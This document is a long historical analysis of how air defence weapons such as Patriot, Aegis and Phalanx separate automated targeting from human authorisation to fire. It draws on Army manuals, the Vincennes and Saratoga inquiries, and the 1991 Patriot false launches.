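# Standby and manual modes as safeguards against automatic fire in air defence weapons

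## How a Patriot battery gets from a radar track to a launch

Air defence weapons shoot at aircraft and missiles from the ground or from ships. Because an attack may leave a crew very little time, some of these weapons can detect, follow and fire at an object without a human order. At that speed, they can shoot down a friendly aircraft before anyone notices the mistake. Killing one's own or allied forces by mistake is called fratricide, or friendly fire. One safeguard is two-step authorisation, in which the machine may track and select a target but a person must act separately to allow a launch. That person can either order fire at the target or arm a launcher that the crew has kept on standby.

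The US Army's Patriot missile system allows both. Patriot entered service in January 1984 as a defence against aircraft, and from 1988 the Army gave it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Two public Army field manuals describe how a crew operates it. *Operations and Training Patriot* (17 February 1987) describes an engagement in nine steps, from the radar's search to the check on whether the missile hit. *FM 44-85* (21 February 1997) lists the switches and lamps on the consoles. Many of the exact values in the computer's rules are secret, and the Army has changed the missiles and software since the manuals were published. The manuals are good evidence for the order of the steps and for who does what, but weaker evidence for what a crew sees on its screens today.

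### The crew and its equipment

A Patriot battery consists of one radar, one control station and its launchers. In the 1987 layout, it had up to eight launchers with four missiles each, and six batteries normally made up a battalion. The radar's flat antenna stays still while electronics steer the beam. Nobody sits in the radar or stands by the launchers during operation. Once a launcher crew has finished its checks and the commander agrees, the crew turns a key switch from local to remote and has one minute to get at least 90 metres away. The control station then operates the launcher by data link.

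The control station is a truck-mounted shelter and the only part of the battery staffed during the air battle. The tactical control officer and an enlisted tactical control assistant sit at consoles, and a third person looks after the radios. In the 1987 manual, one console is used to start and watch engagements, and the other to make sure that the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the officer as identifying targets and deciding whether to engage, and the assistant as firing the missile. That division comes from a newspaper interview, but it fits the manual, where the assistant presses the engage switch.

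Battalion headquarters directs the batteries from a similar shelter, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at two consoles. Headquarters has no radar, so its computer works on the tracks that the batteries send in. Links connect it to the brigade, neighbouring battalions and the air force's control centres.

### What "manual" leaves to the machine

Patriot has two engagement modes. In manual mode, which the Army's manuals call semiautomatic, the system tracks targets and recommends engagements but fires only if an operator orders it to. In automatic mode, it fires at tracks that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. Bertuccelli called the first management by consent and the second management by exception.

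In manual mode, the crew decides whether to fire, but the computer still runs the search, builds the tracks, ranks the threats and calculates when a shot has a good chance of hitting. After the order to fire, it picks the launcher, runs the countdown and guides the missile. The crew bases its decision largely on the computer's output, so an operator with no outside information can only check the computer's conclusion against the computer's own data.

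Identification has a separate switch with its own automatic and manual settings, so the software may still determine whose aircraft it is. In 1987 the U.S. Army preferred automatic identification, even when a higher headquarters held the right to identify, because it judged that software labels tracks faster, more reliably and more consistently than people do. A crew that fired only by hand would therefore normally get its labels of friend, unknown and hostile from the computer.

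A launcher can fire when set to ready but not when set to standby. (The 1997 console labels the ready setting "operate", but crews and later writers call it "ready".) The launcher setting is independent of the engagement mode, so a battery can be in automatic mode with every launcher on standby. The computer then continues to select targets but cannot fire. When an operator returns a launcher to ready, the computer may immediately fire at any track that still meets its criteria, without a further order.

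In manual mode, the crew therefore orders fire on a particular track. In automatic mode, an order to bring launchers from standby to ready does not specify a track, and the computer selects the target. In war, crews relied on manual mode after false launches in 1991, and on standby in 2003, when the batteries were still in automatic mode.

### From an echo to a track

An engagement begins with a search, in which the computer directs the radar beam through an assigned sector of sky. When an object returns an echo, the computer opens a track, which is a record of that object's position, speed and course. The operators have little to do at this point. They can narrow the search, at the risk of detecting something late or not at all. They can also drop a track, but the radar will probably pick the object up again if it is still in view.

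Once a track is steady, the battery reports it to battalion headquarters. The computer there compares it with tracks from other batteries, neighbouring battalions and the brigade. If it matches one of them, headquarters treats the two as a single object and sends the battery the existing information on it, including its identity so far. If it matches none, headquarters creates a new record. Small errors in the recorded position or direction of a radar can spoil the comparison, so that one aircraft appears in different places to different batteries. Headquarters has a calibration routine to correct these errors.

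A jamming aircraft can hide its distance from a radar. A single radar can then measure only the direction of the jamming, and headquarters needs bearings from at least three batteries to fix the aircraft's position reliably. A battery operating alone has neither this fix nor other units' information about which aircraft are friendly or hostile.

Classification is the computer's judgement of what kind of object a track is. In 1987 the manual dealt with aircraft and gave operators only a narrow role in classification. If the computer identified a jamming source as a "repeater", which sends back false echoes, an operator could compare two traces on the screen and enter a code for genuine, false or undecided. Classification mattered more after the Army adapted Patriot to ballistic missiles, because they leave so little time. Bertuccelli gave flight times of six to seven minutes for the Iraqi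 Al Hussein missile and three to four for the Al Samoud.

A mistake here produces a false track, which corresponds to no real object or to the wrong kind of object. Every later step relies on the track being correct, so the computer can rank a false track, recommend a launch time for it and assign a launcher to it just as it would for a real one.

### Identification by points

Identification means judging who the object belongs to. In the automatic setting, the computer keeps a score for each track and updates it every few seconds. It adds points when the track fits the pattern of a friendly aircraft and subtracts points when the track breaks a rule in a way that suggests it is hostile. The criteria include where the object came from, whether it is inside a corridor reserved for friendly flights, whether it has entered a prohibited area, how fast it is going, whether it appeared suddenly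 and whether it is jamming. The computer labels the track "friend" or "assumed friend" if the score is high enough and "hostile" if it is low enough. A track with a score in between remains "unknown".

Before this scoring begins, operators enter the corridors and areas, usually at battalion headquarters, and choose one of three sets of scoring weights, for peacetime, a raised alert or war. Batteries that use different weights or maps will label the same aircraft differently. A pilot earns no credit for keeping to a corridor that is missing from a battery's computer.

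The strongest evidence in the score comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A valid answer in Mode 4, the encrypted military code, immediately makes the track a "true friend", whether identification is automatic or manual. It overrides even a label that an operator has assigned. Operators can revoke the "true friend" label but cannot assign it. An answer in Mode 3, which civil aircraft also use, counts for less, and an operator may have to change the label to friend by hand.

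IFF can show that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile, because a missing reply may be due to an enemy aircraft, a broken transponder or a fault in the battery's own equipment. The other criteria in the score are meant to fill that gap, but they are indirect because they are based on how an aircraft behaves, and a friendly pilot in trouble may behave oddly.

The operators can overrule the software's identification of a track by pressing a switch for friend, unknown or hostile. A higher headquarters can also overrule it. In the manual identification setting, every track starts as unknown and the crew has to label it. When two batteries, or a battery and the brigade, disagree about a track and the computer cannot resolve the conflict, the tactical director or the assistant at battalion headquarters gets an alert, decides which identity is right and has the others corrected.

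### Which tracks the computer may shoot at

The computer uses both a target's identity and a weapons control status to determine whether a shot is permitted. Higher command sets the status for the whole battalion, and it can differ from one block of airspace to another. The 1997 manual defines three statuses. Under weapons hold, a battery fires only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under weapons tight, it fires only at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at any target not positively identified as a friend. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual shows how each status affects what the software may do without human help.

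| Status | Track labelled hostile | Track labelled unknown | Track labelled friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | No automatic fire; an operator can order a launch | No automatic fire | No fire |
| Weapons tight | Automatic fire possible | No automatic fire | No fire |
| Weapons free | Automatic fire possible | Automatic fire possible | No fire |

A battery in automatic mode still needs a human order to shoot at an aircraft in a weapons hold area. The Army recommended hold areas around refuelling zones and combat air patrols for this reason. If nobody selects a status, the computer defaults to weapons tight. Operators can engage a track labelled friendly only after changing the label to hostile, which adds another deliberate step.

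The scheme's weakness is that it relies on the label to protect friendly aircraft. Under weapons tight, a friendly aircraft labelled hostile is as exposed as an enemy aircraft.

### The queue and the order to fire

For every track that it may engage, the computer checks whether the object threatens a place on the battery's list of places to protect. In 1987 the list could hold up to 16 places, six of them active at a time, each with a priority from 1 to 8. It includes the battery's own position only if the crew has entered it. The computer uses the track's speed and heading to work out how long the battery can wait and still hit the target before it reaches the protected place.

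The computer ranks targets by urgency in a list the Army calls the to-be-engaged queue, which it re-evaluates every second. The order on the battery's screen changes only when the assistant presses a switch to refresh it, but a blinking number shows when it is out of date. Headquarters keeps a queue for the whole battalion and works out which battery has the best shot, without knowing which targets are on each battery's own list or in what order. By 1997, under the manual, headquarters ranked only targets other than ballistic missiles.

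For each target, the display shows the time until a shot first has a good chance of hitting and the time until the last shot that would still protect the threatened place. In manual mode, the assistant is supposed to fire between these two points and generally engage targets in the order listed. A launch initiated by headquarters requires two people to act. The assistant at headquarters presses a switch that raises an alert in the chosen battery, and the battery's assistant acknowledges the alert and presses the engage switch.

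In automatic mode, the displayed time counts down to when the computer will launch. The crew can set an override time of 0 to 30 seconds, and a target must stay on the list for at least that long before the computer fires at it. A distant target may stay on the list much longer. If the override time is set to zero, the crew has no guaranteed time to object. Headquarters can have a battery fire automatically only if the battery is in automatic mode and under central control.

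Bertuccelli roughly estimated that detection and warning take about 20 seconds, the officer takes 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the target, and selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20. These are classroom estimates, not based on a trial, but they suggest that the whole sequence takes between 50 and 100 seconds before the missile leaves, with all of the variation in the time the officer takes.

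### Launch, guidance and abort

After the order to fire and before launch, the computer checks again whether anyone has changed the target's identity or stopped the engagement. It chooses a launcher, reserves the radar time needed for guidance and sends a last IFF query. If the target returns a valid Mode 4 reply, the computer cancels the launch and relabels the track a true friend. If the valid reply is in one of the weaker codes, the computer puts the engagement on hold.

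If the battery's IFF equipment is out of order, the computer skips this last check and goes on to launch. The crew thus loses the final safeguard when the earlier identification is also least reliable.

When the missile launches, headquarters gets a message and tells the other batteries tracking the same object to cease fire, so that the battalion does not waste missiles on one target. The radar steers the missile described in the 1987 manual by radio to a point just short of the target, then illuminates the target with a special signal. The missile picks up the reflection and relays it to the ground, where the computer calculates the last corrections.

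This dependence on the ground makes it possible to abort. The 1997 console has three switches for stopping an engagement. Hold fire blocks the engagement and destroys any missile already on its way to that target. Cease fire stops further shots but lets a missile in flight continue. Engage hold prevents automatic launches against the target. The names are similar to each other and to "weapons hold", but the effects differ greatly. A crew that wants to save an aircraft from a missile already in flight needs hold fire. Turning off the radar's transmissions also destroys the missiles in flight, but the radar then loses every track.

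After the expected impact, the computer marks the target as a probable kill. If it cannot confirm the kill within a set time, it records a miss and evaluates the target for engagement again.

### Permission from above and fire in self-defence

Rules of engagement are the orders that set when a force may fire and at what. The weapons control status is the part that a crew can enter in the computer. The crew and their commanders must remember much of the rest, including who holds engagement authority, which is the right, at a stated level of command, to order or permit a launch.

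Authority to engage a target with Patriot can lie outside the Army. A diagram in *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the engineering psychologist John Hawley, places it with an air force controlling authority above battalion headquarters. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual gives the example of Europe, where an air force headquarters controlled Patriot fire while the Army's chain of command ran the units in other respects. Whenever friendly air forces controlled the sky, Patriot crews were to expect tight central control to prevent fratricide, because a commander who knows where the friendly aircraft are should have a say before a battery shoots.

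The same manual describes management by exception, in which higher controllers step in only to prevent engagements that the rules prohibit, so central control does not require them to approve each shot. If the data link fails, a battery can work by voice radio. If that fails too, it works alone, using its own radar and following its standing rules.

Even under the strictest status, a crew under attack may fire in self-defence without waiting for a formal order. Threats to a Patriot battery include anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The 1987 layout put decoys against these missiles 400 to 600 metres to one side of the radar.

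A crew's right to fire in self-defence depends on what it believes about the track. The console shows an alert if the computer shows an object heading for the battery and the crew has entered its own position as a place to defend. A false track can also trigger this alert. Because the self-defence rule lets the crew fire without waiting for permission, it also removes from the decision the people most likely to know that the object is friendly, along with the seconds in which the crew could have asked them.

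### An automatic mode from a nuclear defence system

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot for the Army from the late 1970s until the system was fielded in January 1984. He once asked a systems engineer at the main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode came from, and the engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. This account relies on Hawley's memory of one conversation, with no design document to support it, though he was close to the programme at the time.

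Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once people authorised it to start, its computer controlled most of the engagement. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, because there was little time and the risk of a mistaken shot mattered little compared with the warheads that might get through. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly and civil aircraft share the airspace with the enemy and radar returns are harder to interpret. It is therefore more likely to misclassify or misidentify an aircraft, and each mistake may kill a friendly crew.

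Some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to use Patriot, but studies before 1984 supported the opposite view, at least for aircraft. According to Hawley, the engagement logic was too "brittle", meaning it could not deal reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. The computer applies its rules even to cases their designers did not foresee, so it can classify a friendly aircraft as an enemy if the aircraft is outside its corridor and its transponder is silent. A person with the training and the time might remember that a damaged friendly aircraft is on its way home.

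Hawley also complains that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement under way. The manuals list many corridors, weights, areas and priorities, but crews mostly set these before the battle, and they affect how the computer will handle the next track. Once the computer has chosen a target, the crew's main remaining power is to stop the engagement. Hawley considered manual mode, by contrast, only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that came before Patriot, and it kept the operator involved in the decision.

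According to Hawley, the Army first told crews not to use automatic mode. Patriot kept the feature because it was available from Safeguard and because a mass attack in the Cold War might have required it. But in 1987, three years after Patriot was fielded, the Army's manual called automatic the "preferred engagement mode" because of the expected intensity of future conflicts.

Both statements can be true. The manual of February 1987 replaced an edition of June 1984, and the Army may have changed its mind between editions, or different branches of it may have disagreed throughout. Hawley was writing from memory more than thirty years later. The manual dates from the period, but it cannot establish what crews heard in January 1984. It also left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures, so a battery did not have to use automatic mode despite the stated preference for it.

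## How other weapons separate aiming from firing

Patriot's manual mode and standby setting, which have counterparts on warships and gun turrets, are examples of two design patterns: consent before firing and separate arming of the weapon. Designers also use three others: an operator may have time to veto a shot the computer has chosen, a second person or a higher headquarters may have to agree, or the crew may be able to abort a missile after launch. The five patterns guard against different mistakes and add different delays.

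### Consent and veto

If the operator is distracted or cannot decide, a weapon that needs his consent does not fire, but one that he can only veto does. Neither arrangement stops a mistake that the operator shares. If he believes that a friendly aircraft is hostile, he will give the order to fire or let the time for a veto run out.

Requiring consent adds the operator's thinking time to every engagement, including the correct ones. A veto may add no delay, because the operator can think while the target is still coming into range, but a guaranteed pause, such as Patriot's override time, can delay the shot. Against a fast missile, there may be no time for any delay. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, gives this reason for automating such defences in the US Army's interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*.

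Aegis, the system that links the radar, computers and missiles of many American warships, can fire with or without an operator's order. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated from detection to kill, with a radar that can follow more than 100 targets. The crew enters rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, to set how the computer treats each object the radar tracks. The engagement modes range from manual, in which operators order each shot, to Auto-Special, in which Aegis fires at whatever meets the rules unless somebody stops it. The account of Auto-Special comes from Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), not the Navy's page. Scharre interviewed a Navy captain with thirty years' experience, who had never thought of leaving a ship in that mode with nobody aboard to watch it.

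### Arming the weapon separately

A crew can leave Aegis in Auto-Special and still prevent a launch by turning a key. Scharre writes that missiles can launch when the firing-inhibit key is at green but not when it is at red. With the key at red, the crew can run its rules and see what the ship would have shot at. He also mentions hardware cutouts that remove the power needed for a launch. The Navy's inquiry into a 1988 shootdown confirms that an Aegis captain had a firing key but does not explain how it worked.

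Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles, has a similar pair of controls. In automatic mode, its computer picks the target, opens fire and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, though an operator can override it. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) confirms that the gun can do all this by itself. In manual mode, the computer recommends fire and the operator shoots. A separate "hold fire" setting keeps an automatic gun from shooting. On the day in 1988 that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, it had one Phalanx out of order and another in automatic anti-air mode with hold fire on, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). That is close to a Patriot battery in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, although hold fire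 on Patriot also destroys missiles in flight.

The South Korean Super aEgis II, a land-based gun turret, requires both arming and consent. According to press reports, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate command to fire. These reports are weaker evidence than a manual or an official inquiry, and it is unclear from them whether the password opens a physical lock or only changes a software setting.

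Separate arming prevents a launch that nobody intended, whether it would have come from a slip of the hand or a computer's choice of target. It does not stop a crew that has misunderstood the situation from arming the weapon on purpose. The delay it adds depends on where the control is. Turning a key takes a second or two, but if the switches are on the launcher itself, a crewman may have to walk to it.

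### Barriers in hardware, in software and in orders

These controls also fail in different ways. A hardware interlock physically breaks the launch circuit, for example with an open switch or a missing plug, so it works even if the computer is wrong. A software setting, such as an engagement mode, works only while the program behaves as the crew expects and the crew knows which setting is on. A standing order depends on people hearing it correctly and remembering it.

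One US Navy training slide, *Weapon Posture 1*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers all three. In this posture, the crew has installed the mechanical or electrical firing devices, so the hardware no longer prevents a shot. The commander decides whether the software may track and engage automatically. Orders govern the posture, which is appropriate for live firing exercises or when higher command directs it. Operators must still take further steps before any weapon can fire. A ship "in auto-engage" may therefore be one step or several from a launch, depending on which other barriers remain.

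In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force has fielded a weapon. This is fair for a crew in battle, which cannot add a switch. It is too strong over a period of years, because the US Navy changed hardware, checklists and terminology after a 1992 accident on the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga.

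That accident is also the clearest case of hardware interlocks working as designed but failing to prevent harm. Saratoga was in a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean when an officer decided, at short notice, to simulate an attack on three allied ships with Sea Sparrow, a short-range defensive missile. A supervisor had just woken the missile crew, and nobody briefed them. According to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* (2021), a console operator in the ship's combat centre passed on an order at 23:54 to "arm and tune" the missiles. The missile crew took these words to mean a real engagement, but the two officers who had approved the order did not know that.

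One of the crew asked whether this was the real thing. The console operator said it was, without checking with either officer. A crewman then went to the launcher, set the switches from "inhibit" to "arm" and turned the plugs from "safe" to "operate". Shortly after midnight, on a further order, the man at the firing console pressed the "firing authorized" button and then the fire button. Two missiles hit the Turkish ship Muavenet 17 seconds after launch, killing five people, including her commanding officer.

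Ten minutes passed between the order to arm and the launch, so lack of time does not explain the failure. The crew operated every control deliberately and in the right order. The court of inquiry found that the men at the launcher had no way to tell friend from foe themselves, and that their only link with the combat centre was the console operator who had misled them.

### Agreement by someone else

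At least five people handled the orders on Saratoga, but this gave no protection because each passed on or acted on what the person before had said. A second person can stop a mistake if he has information that the first lacks, such as another radar's picture or a flight plan. He can also stop a rogue or confused operator who acts without orders. If he has only the first person's report, he can judge only whether it would justify a shot if it were true.

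Making the call and getting an answer takes time, and a broken link may mean that no answer comes. One of the court's proposals was a quicker version of the same safeguard. It would have given the officers in the combat centre equipment to veto a launch themselves, so that they would not have to rely on a chain of spoken orders.

### Aborting after launch

An abort control does not delay the launch, and it can save the target if someone discovers the mistake during the missile's few seconds of flight. On Saratoga, the mistake became clear when the console operator reported the launch and the officer in charge replied that it was all an exercise, but the missiles hit seconds later. An abort helps only if somebody discovers the error and reaches the control, and the missile still accepts commands after launch. Patriot's missiles do, but as Scharre points out, nobody can recall a fire-and-forget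 missile.

A gun crew can only stop rounds that haven't been fired yet, and sometimes can't stop even those. A machine gun with a worn catch may keep firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger, until someone breaks the ammunition belt. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun kept firing in this way on a firing range and killed nine soldiers. Scharre thinks a mechanical fault was the likely cause, in which case a software command to cease fire might not have stopped the gun.

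### Iran Air Flight 655: what the ship recorded

On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed about 290 people. The crew had misidentified the airliner. The victims were civilians, so this was not fratricide, but a crew can misidentify a friendly aircraft too. In 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter in what US Fleet Forces Command calls a friendly fire incident.

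Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had second-by-second tapes of the ship's radar and computer data, so his team could compare them with the crew's memories. His evidence had gaps because Iran supplied neither wreckage nor flight recorders. The inquiry was also an American military investigation of an American ship, and the public version omits most of the rules of engagement and the section on how the crew had set up the combat system.

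The crew had reason to expect an attack. The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats since 06:43 Greenwich time. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit USS Stark by mistake, and revised rules made clear that American captains did not have to wait to be fired on. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend.

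Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles (87 km) away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. From then until the missiles hit, the ship's computers recorded it climbing steadily inside a civil airway 20 nautical miles wide. It answered IFF queries only in Mode 3, which is not a purely military mode.

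### How the crew came to see a fighter

The identification supervisor had to move the query window on his separate IFF display by hand. He left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The display then showed a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far. The ship's computers never attached the code to the track.

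The supervisor announced a possible F-14 on the internal voice circuit, and another operator labelled it "F-14" on the large screen used by the captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers. The supervisor had looked at the airline timetable, but the flight's late departure made it a poor guide. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, some 18 miles away, two men judged that it was an airliner, and their captain considered it no threat. The published timeline, from which censors have cut many entries, contains no message passing either judgement to Vincennes.

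At 06:51 the crew of Vincennes reported an approaching F-14 to Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from another ship, and said they meant to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification. The crew sent repeated warnings on the military and international distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably not listening because he was busy with the climb and two control centres, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

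When the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, the senior air defence officer asked to fire. Rogers waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. At the airliner's speed, this gave him about another minute and a half. Requiring consent is meant to allow this kind of delay, but the new information that arrived during it was false. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer tracking it began to report that it was descending, although it was climbing past 11,000 feet.

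The large screen did not show altitude. The senior air defence officer could have seen the true altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report to Rogers without looking. He later said he had worked with these men and had no reason to doubt them. Rogers considered the gunboats the more immediate danger and relied on him.

It remains unclear why the petty officer reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress fits what he sees to a story he already believes. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the man called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his screen. The crew's memories do not help much. Several men recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or near the launch, but the tapes show the airliner at that height only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile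 hit.

### Why the acts of firing did not stop the launch

The launch involved several deliberate acts. The missile supervisor had the order to "take" the target and asked the air warfare coordinator to confirm it aloud, and the coordinator did. Rogers turned the firing key. The supervisor pressed the "firing authorize" button when the airliner was 10 nautical miles away. Two missiles hit the airliner at a range of 8 nautical miles and an altitude of 13,500 feet.

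Each of these acts confirmed that somebody in authority wanted to fire, but none required anyone to look again at the aircraft's height or its IFF reply. Less's agreement had the same weakness, because it relied on the ship's own report. Rogers had moved his most experienced air defence officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced man as air warfare coordinator. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that this had removed a double check. An abort control would have helped little, because the missiles flew for roughly 20 seconds and nobody aboard learned in that time that the target was an airliner.

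The reviewers disagreed about whether accurate information would have changed the outcome. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. Crist believed that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that correcting this one report would have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and Rogers had almost no time left. Crowe had told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. The *Los Angeles Times* contrasted both claims with Fogarty's findings in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

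Crowe is probably right that Rogers could not resolve every doubt in the last minute. But Rogers had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided, and checking the right console would have taken a few seconds. The reported descent was also one of the few signs that seemed to distinguish an attacker from a climbing airliner.

Aegis would not necessarily have done better in Auto-Special. The computers had the correct altitude, but Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and an operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". Under rules that allowed fire at any such track approaching the ship, automatic mode might have killed the same people sooner. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screen, and to find a way to make the IFF query window follow the selected track automatically. None of his technical recommendations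 would have changed the firing controls.

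## 1991 to 2002: manual mode after false launches, then automatic mode for ballistic missiles

Patriot was first used in combat in January 1991, when an American-led coalition attacked the Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait. Much of the public evidence on its false launches comes from *Iraq's Scud Ballistic Missiles* (2000), a Department of Defense report written for veterans with unexplained illnesses. Investigators used unit logs, messages and later studies to establish which of the reported missile attacks had really happened, because a missile could have carried chemical weapons. They found that Patriot batteries had repeatedly reacted to missiles that did not exist.

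### The first week of the air war

The air campaign began on 17 January. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a chapter of that study, the batteries' computers at first directed the response to each threat automatically, and soldiers had no role in deciding whether to fire. Patriot's design did leave them a veto, but an operator could use it only if he noticed in time that the computer was wrong.

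The false targets began on 18 January, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in eastern Saudi Arabia, got credit for the first interception of a Scud, the Soviet-designed ballistic missile that Iraq fired in several versions. Iraq's first real missile attack on the theatre came at 21:43 on 20 January. On the 18th, one Army unit reported seeing a Scud heading south, and three powerful explosions went off over the air base. According to one unit's chronology, the explosions came from bombs that a friendly aircraft had released over a jettison area. Another missile was reported to have hit Khobar, where American troops were living. Everyone in the area put on full chemical protection, and a reconnaissance vehicle searched for chemical agents and found none.

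The investigators found only one record from the time that correctly described the reports of missiles on 18 January as a mistake. Most of the other records did not link that day's events to false targets until after the war. A crew that fires at a false target can easily believe it has destroyed a Scud, because its missile flies off and nothing hits the base, so it has no reason to distrust the computer next time.

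During the war, the Los Angeles Times' *Patriots Apparently Doing Flawlessly but Saudis Silent* reported that the official Saudi Press Agency had issued an unusual statement. Citing a source in the joint American-Saudi command, the agency said that a technical error had caused two Patriots in Riyadh to launch by accident.

The Department of Defense counted 20 false target detections. The batteries did not fire at every one, but they fired either 22 or 24 missiles in total, so they must have fired more than one at some false targets. The department's endnotes attribute the two missile totals to a secret assessment of July 1991 for the Army's missile command and an article of September 1992 in the trade newspaper *Defense Week*.

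In the same article, an Army official blamed electronic noise from American equipment, including airborne warning aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, test equipment, airport radars and communications systems. A radar finds objects by detecting echoes of its own signal, but the back of the Patriot radar was open to signals from other transmitters. Software flaws let the computer process these stray signals as if they came from a real object. This produced a false track, which could lead to a launch in automatic mode if it met the computer's criteria.

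None of these missiles hit a friendly aircraft, according to Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" in automatic mode, which people at the time blamed on errors in classification and identification. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2004) says that American aircraft flying north over Patriot batteries tested their jammers before entering hostile airspace, and that the signals sometimes led a battery to pick out the passing aircraft and prepare to fire at it. The operators stopped the sequence each time. If this account is true, the operators' veto worked, but StrategyPage names no source, unit or date.

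### What ended the false launches

The Army changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars to keep stray signals out. Patriot units also switched from automatic to manual mode. The Department of Defense found no evidence that Patriots engaged a false target after 23 January, and said this was "presumably" because of the repairs.

The investigators had reason to be cautious, because they had no date for either repair. They wrote only that the software and the shrouds "eventually" solved the problem, which could mean days or several weeks later.

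The change of mode is a little easier to date. The Department of Defense's endnotes give two sources for it. One is Simon's *The Patriot Missile. Performance in the Gulf War Reviewed* (1996), an article published by the Center for Defense Information, a private research group. The other is an Army summary, "Patriot TBM Engagement Modes" (TBM stands for tactical ballistic missile), dated 24 January 1991, one day after the last known engagement of a false target. The investigators cited the summary without quoting it, so their study does not show whether it ordered a change, recorded one that units had already made, or only compared the options.

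In manual mode, a false track still appears on the screen, but no missile launches until an operator orders it. The shrouds and the new software were meant to keep false tracks from forming. A count of false tracks for late January and February would therefore show which measure stopped the false launches. The logs are a poor basis for such a count, because a launch leaves more of a record than a track that a crew saw and ignored. The investigators' wording refers to engagements, so false tracks could still have appeared after 23 January.

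Other changes may have helped too. StrategyPage claims that pilots were warned not to test their electronic equipment near Patriot batteries, which would have removed one source of the signals. False alarms of all kinds also became rarer after the first eight days of the war, and the investigators thought better human judgement or new procedures might explain the drop.

Manual mode may have stopped the false launches at about 23 January, before repairs dealt with the false tracks. Alternatively, a quick repair may have stopped them and made the change of mode unnecessary. The dates fit both explanations equally well, so the end of the false launches does not show that manual mode worked as a safeguard.

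Satellite warnings might have helped a person do better than the computer. Satellites detected the heat of Iraqi launches, and the American command passed warnings to the whole theatre within minutes. The false targets of 18 January appeared without any such warning. An operator who knew that no satellite had seen a launch would have had a reason to hold fire that was independent of his own radar. That reason would not have been conclusive, because the warning system also made mistakes. The investigators counted at least 60 false alarms apart from the Patriot cases, and they believed that most began when satellites picked up other sources of heat, such as exploding bombs or flares.

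### What the Army kept after the war

Hawley's account of the war does not mention a change to manual mode. He says the crews switched to automatic, engaged the first Scud and so showed the Army a capability it badly wanted. In his view, the Army came home "very full of itself", which led to complacency and then to an unwarranted trust in automatic mode. By 1992, he says, it had chosen to "employ Patriot in automatic mode".

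This need not contradict the Pentagon's study, which covers the war. A precaution that units adopted in January 1991 could have lapsed when they went home or when they regained some confidence in the repaired radars. Neither source describes when the Army dropped it. Hawley was well placed to know what happened next, because in 1992 he was working on a project for the air defence community at Fort Bliss in Texas, home of the Army's air defence school. But he wrote his account 25 years later, and its theme is that the Army ignored his advice.

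Public documents from the period show no standing rule requiring manual mode or standby. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual had called automatic the preferred mode. The opening chapters of its 1997 manual, which cover Patriot's mission, the threat and defence planning, contain no instruction for crews to stay in manual mode or keep launchers on standby. For tactics, techniques and procedures, they refer readers to a companion volume, FM 44-85-1, which the Army had not yet published.

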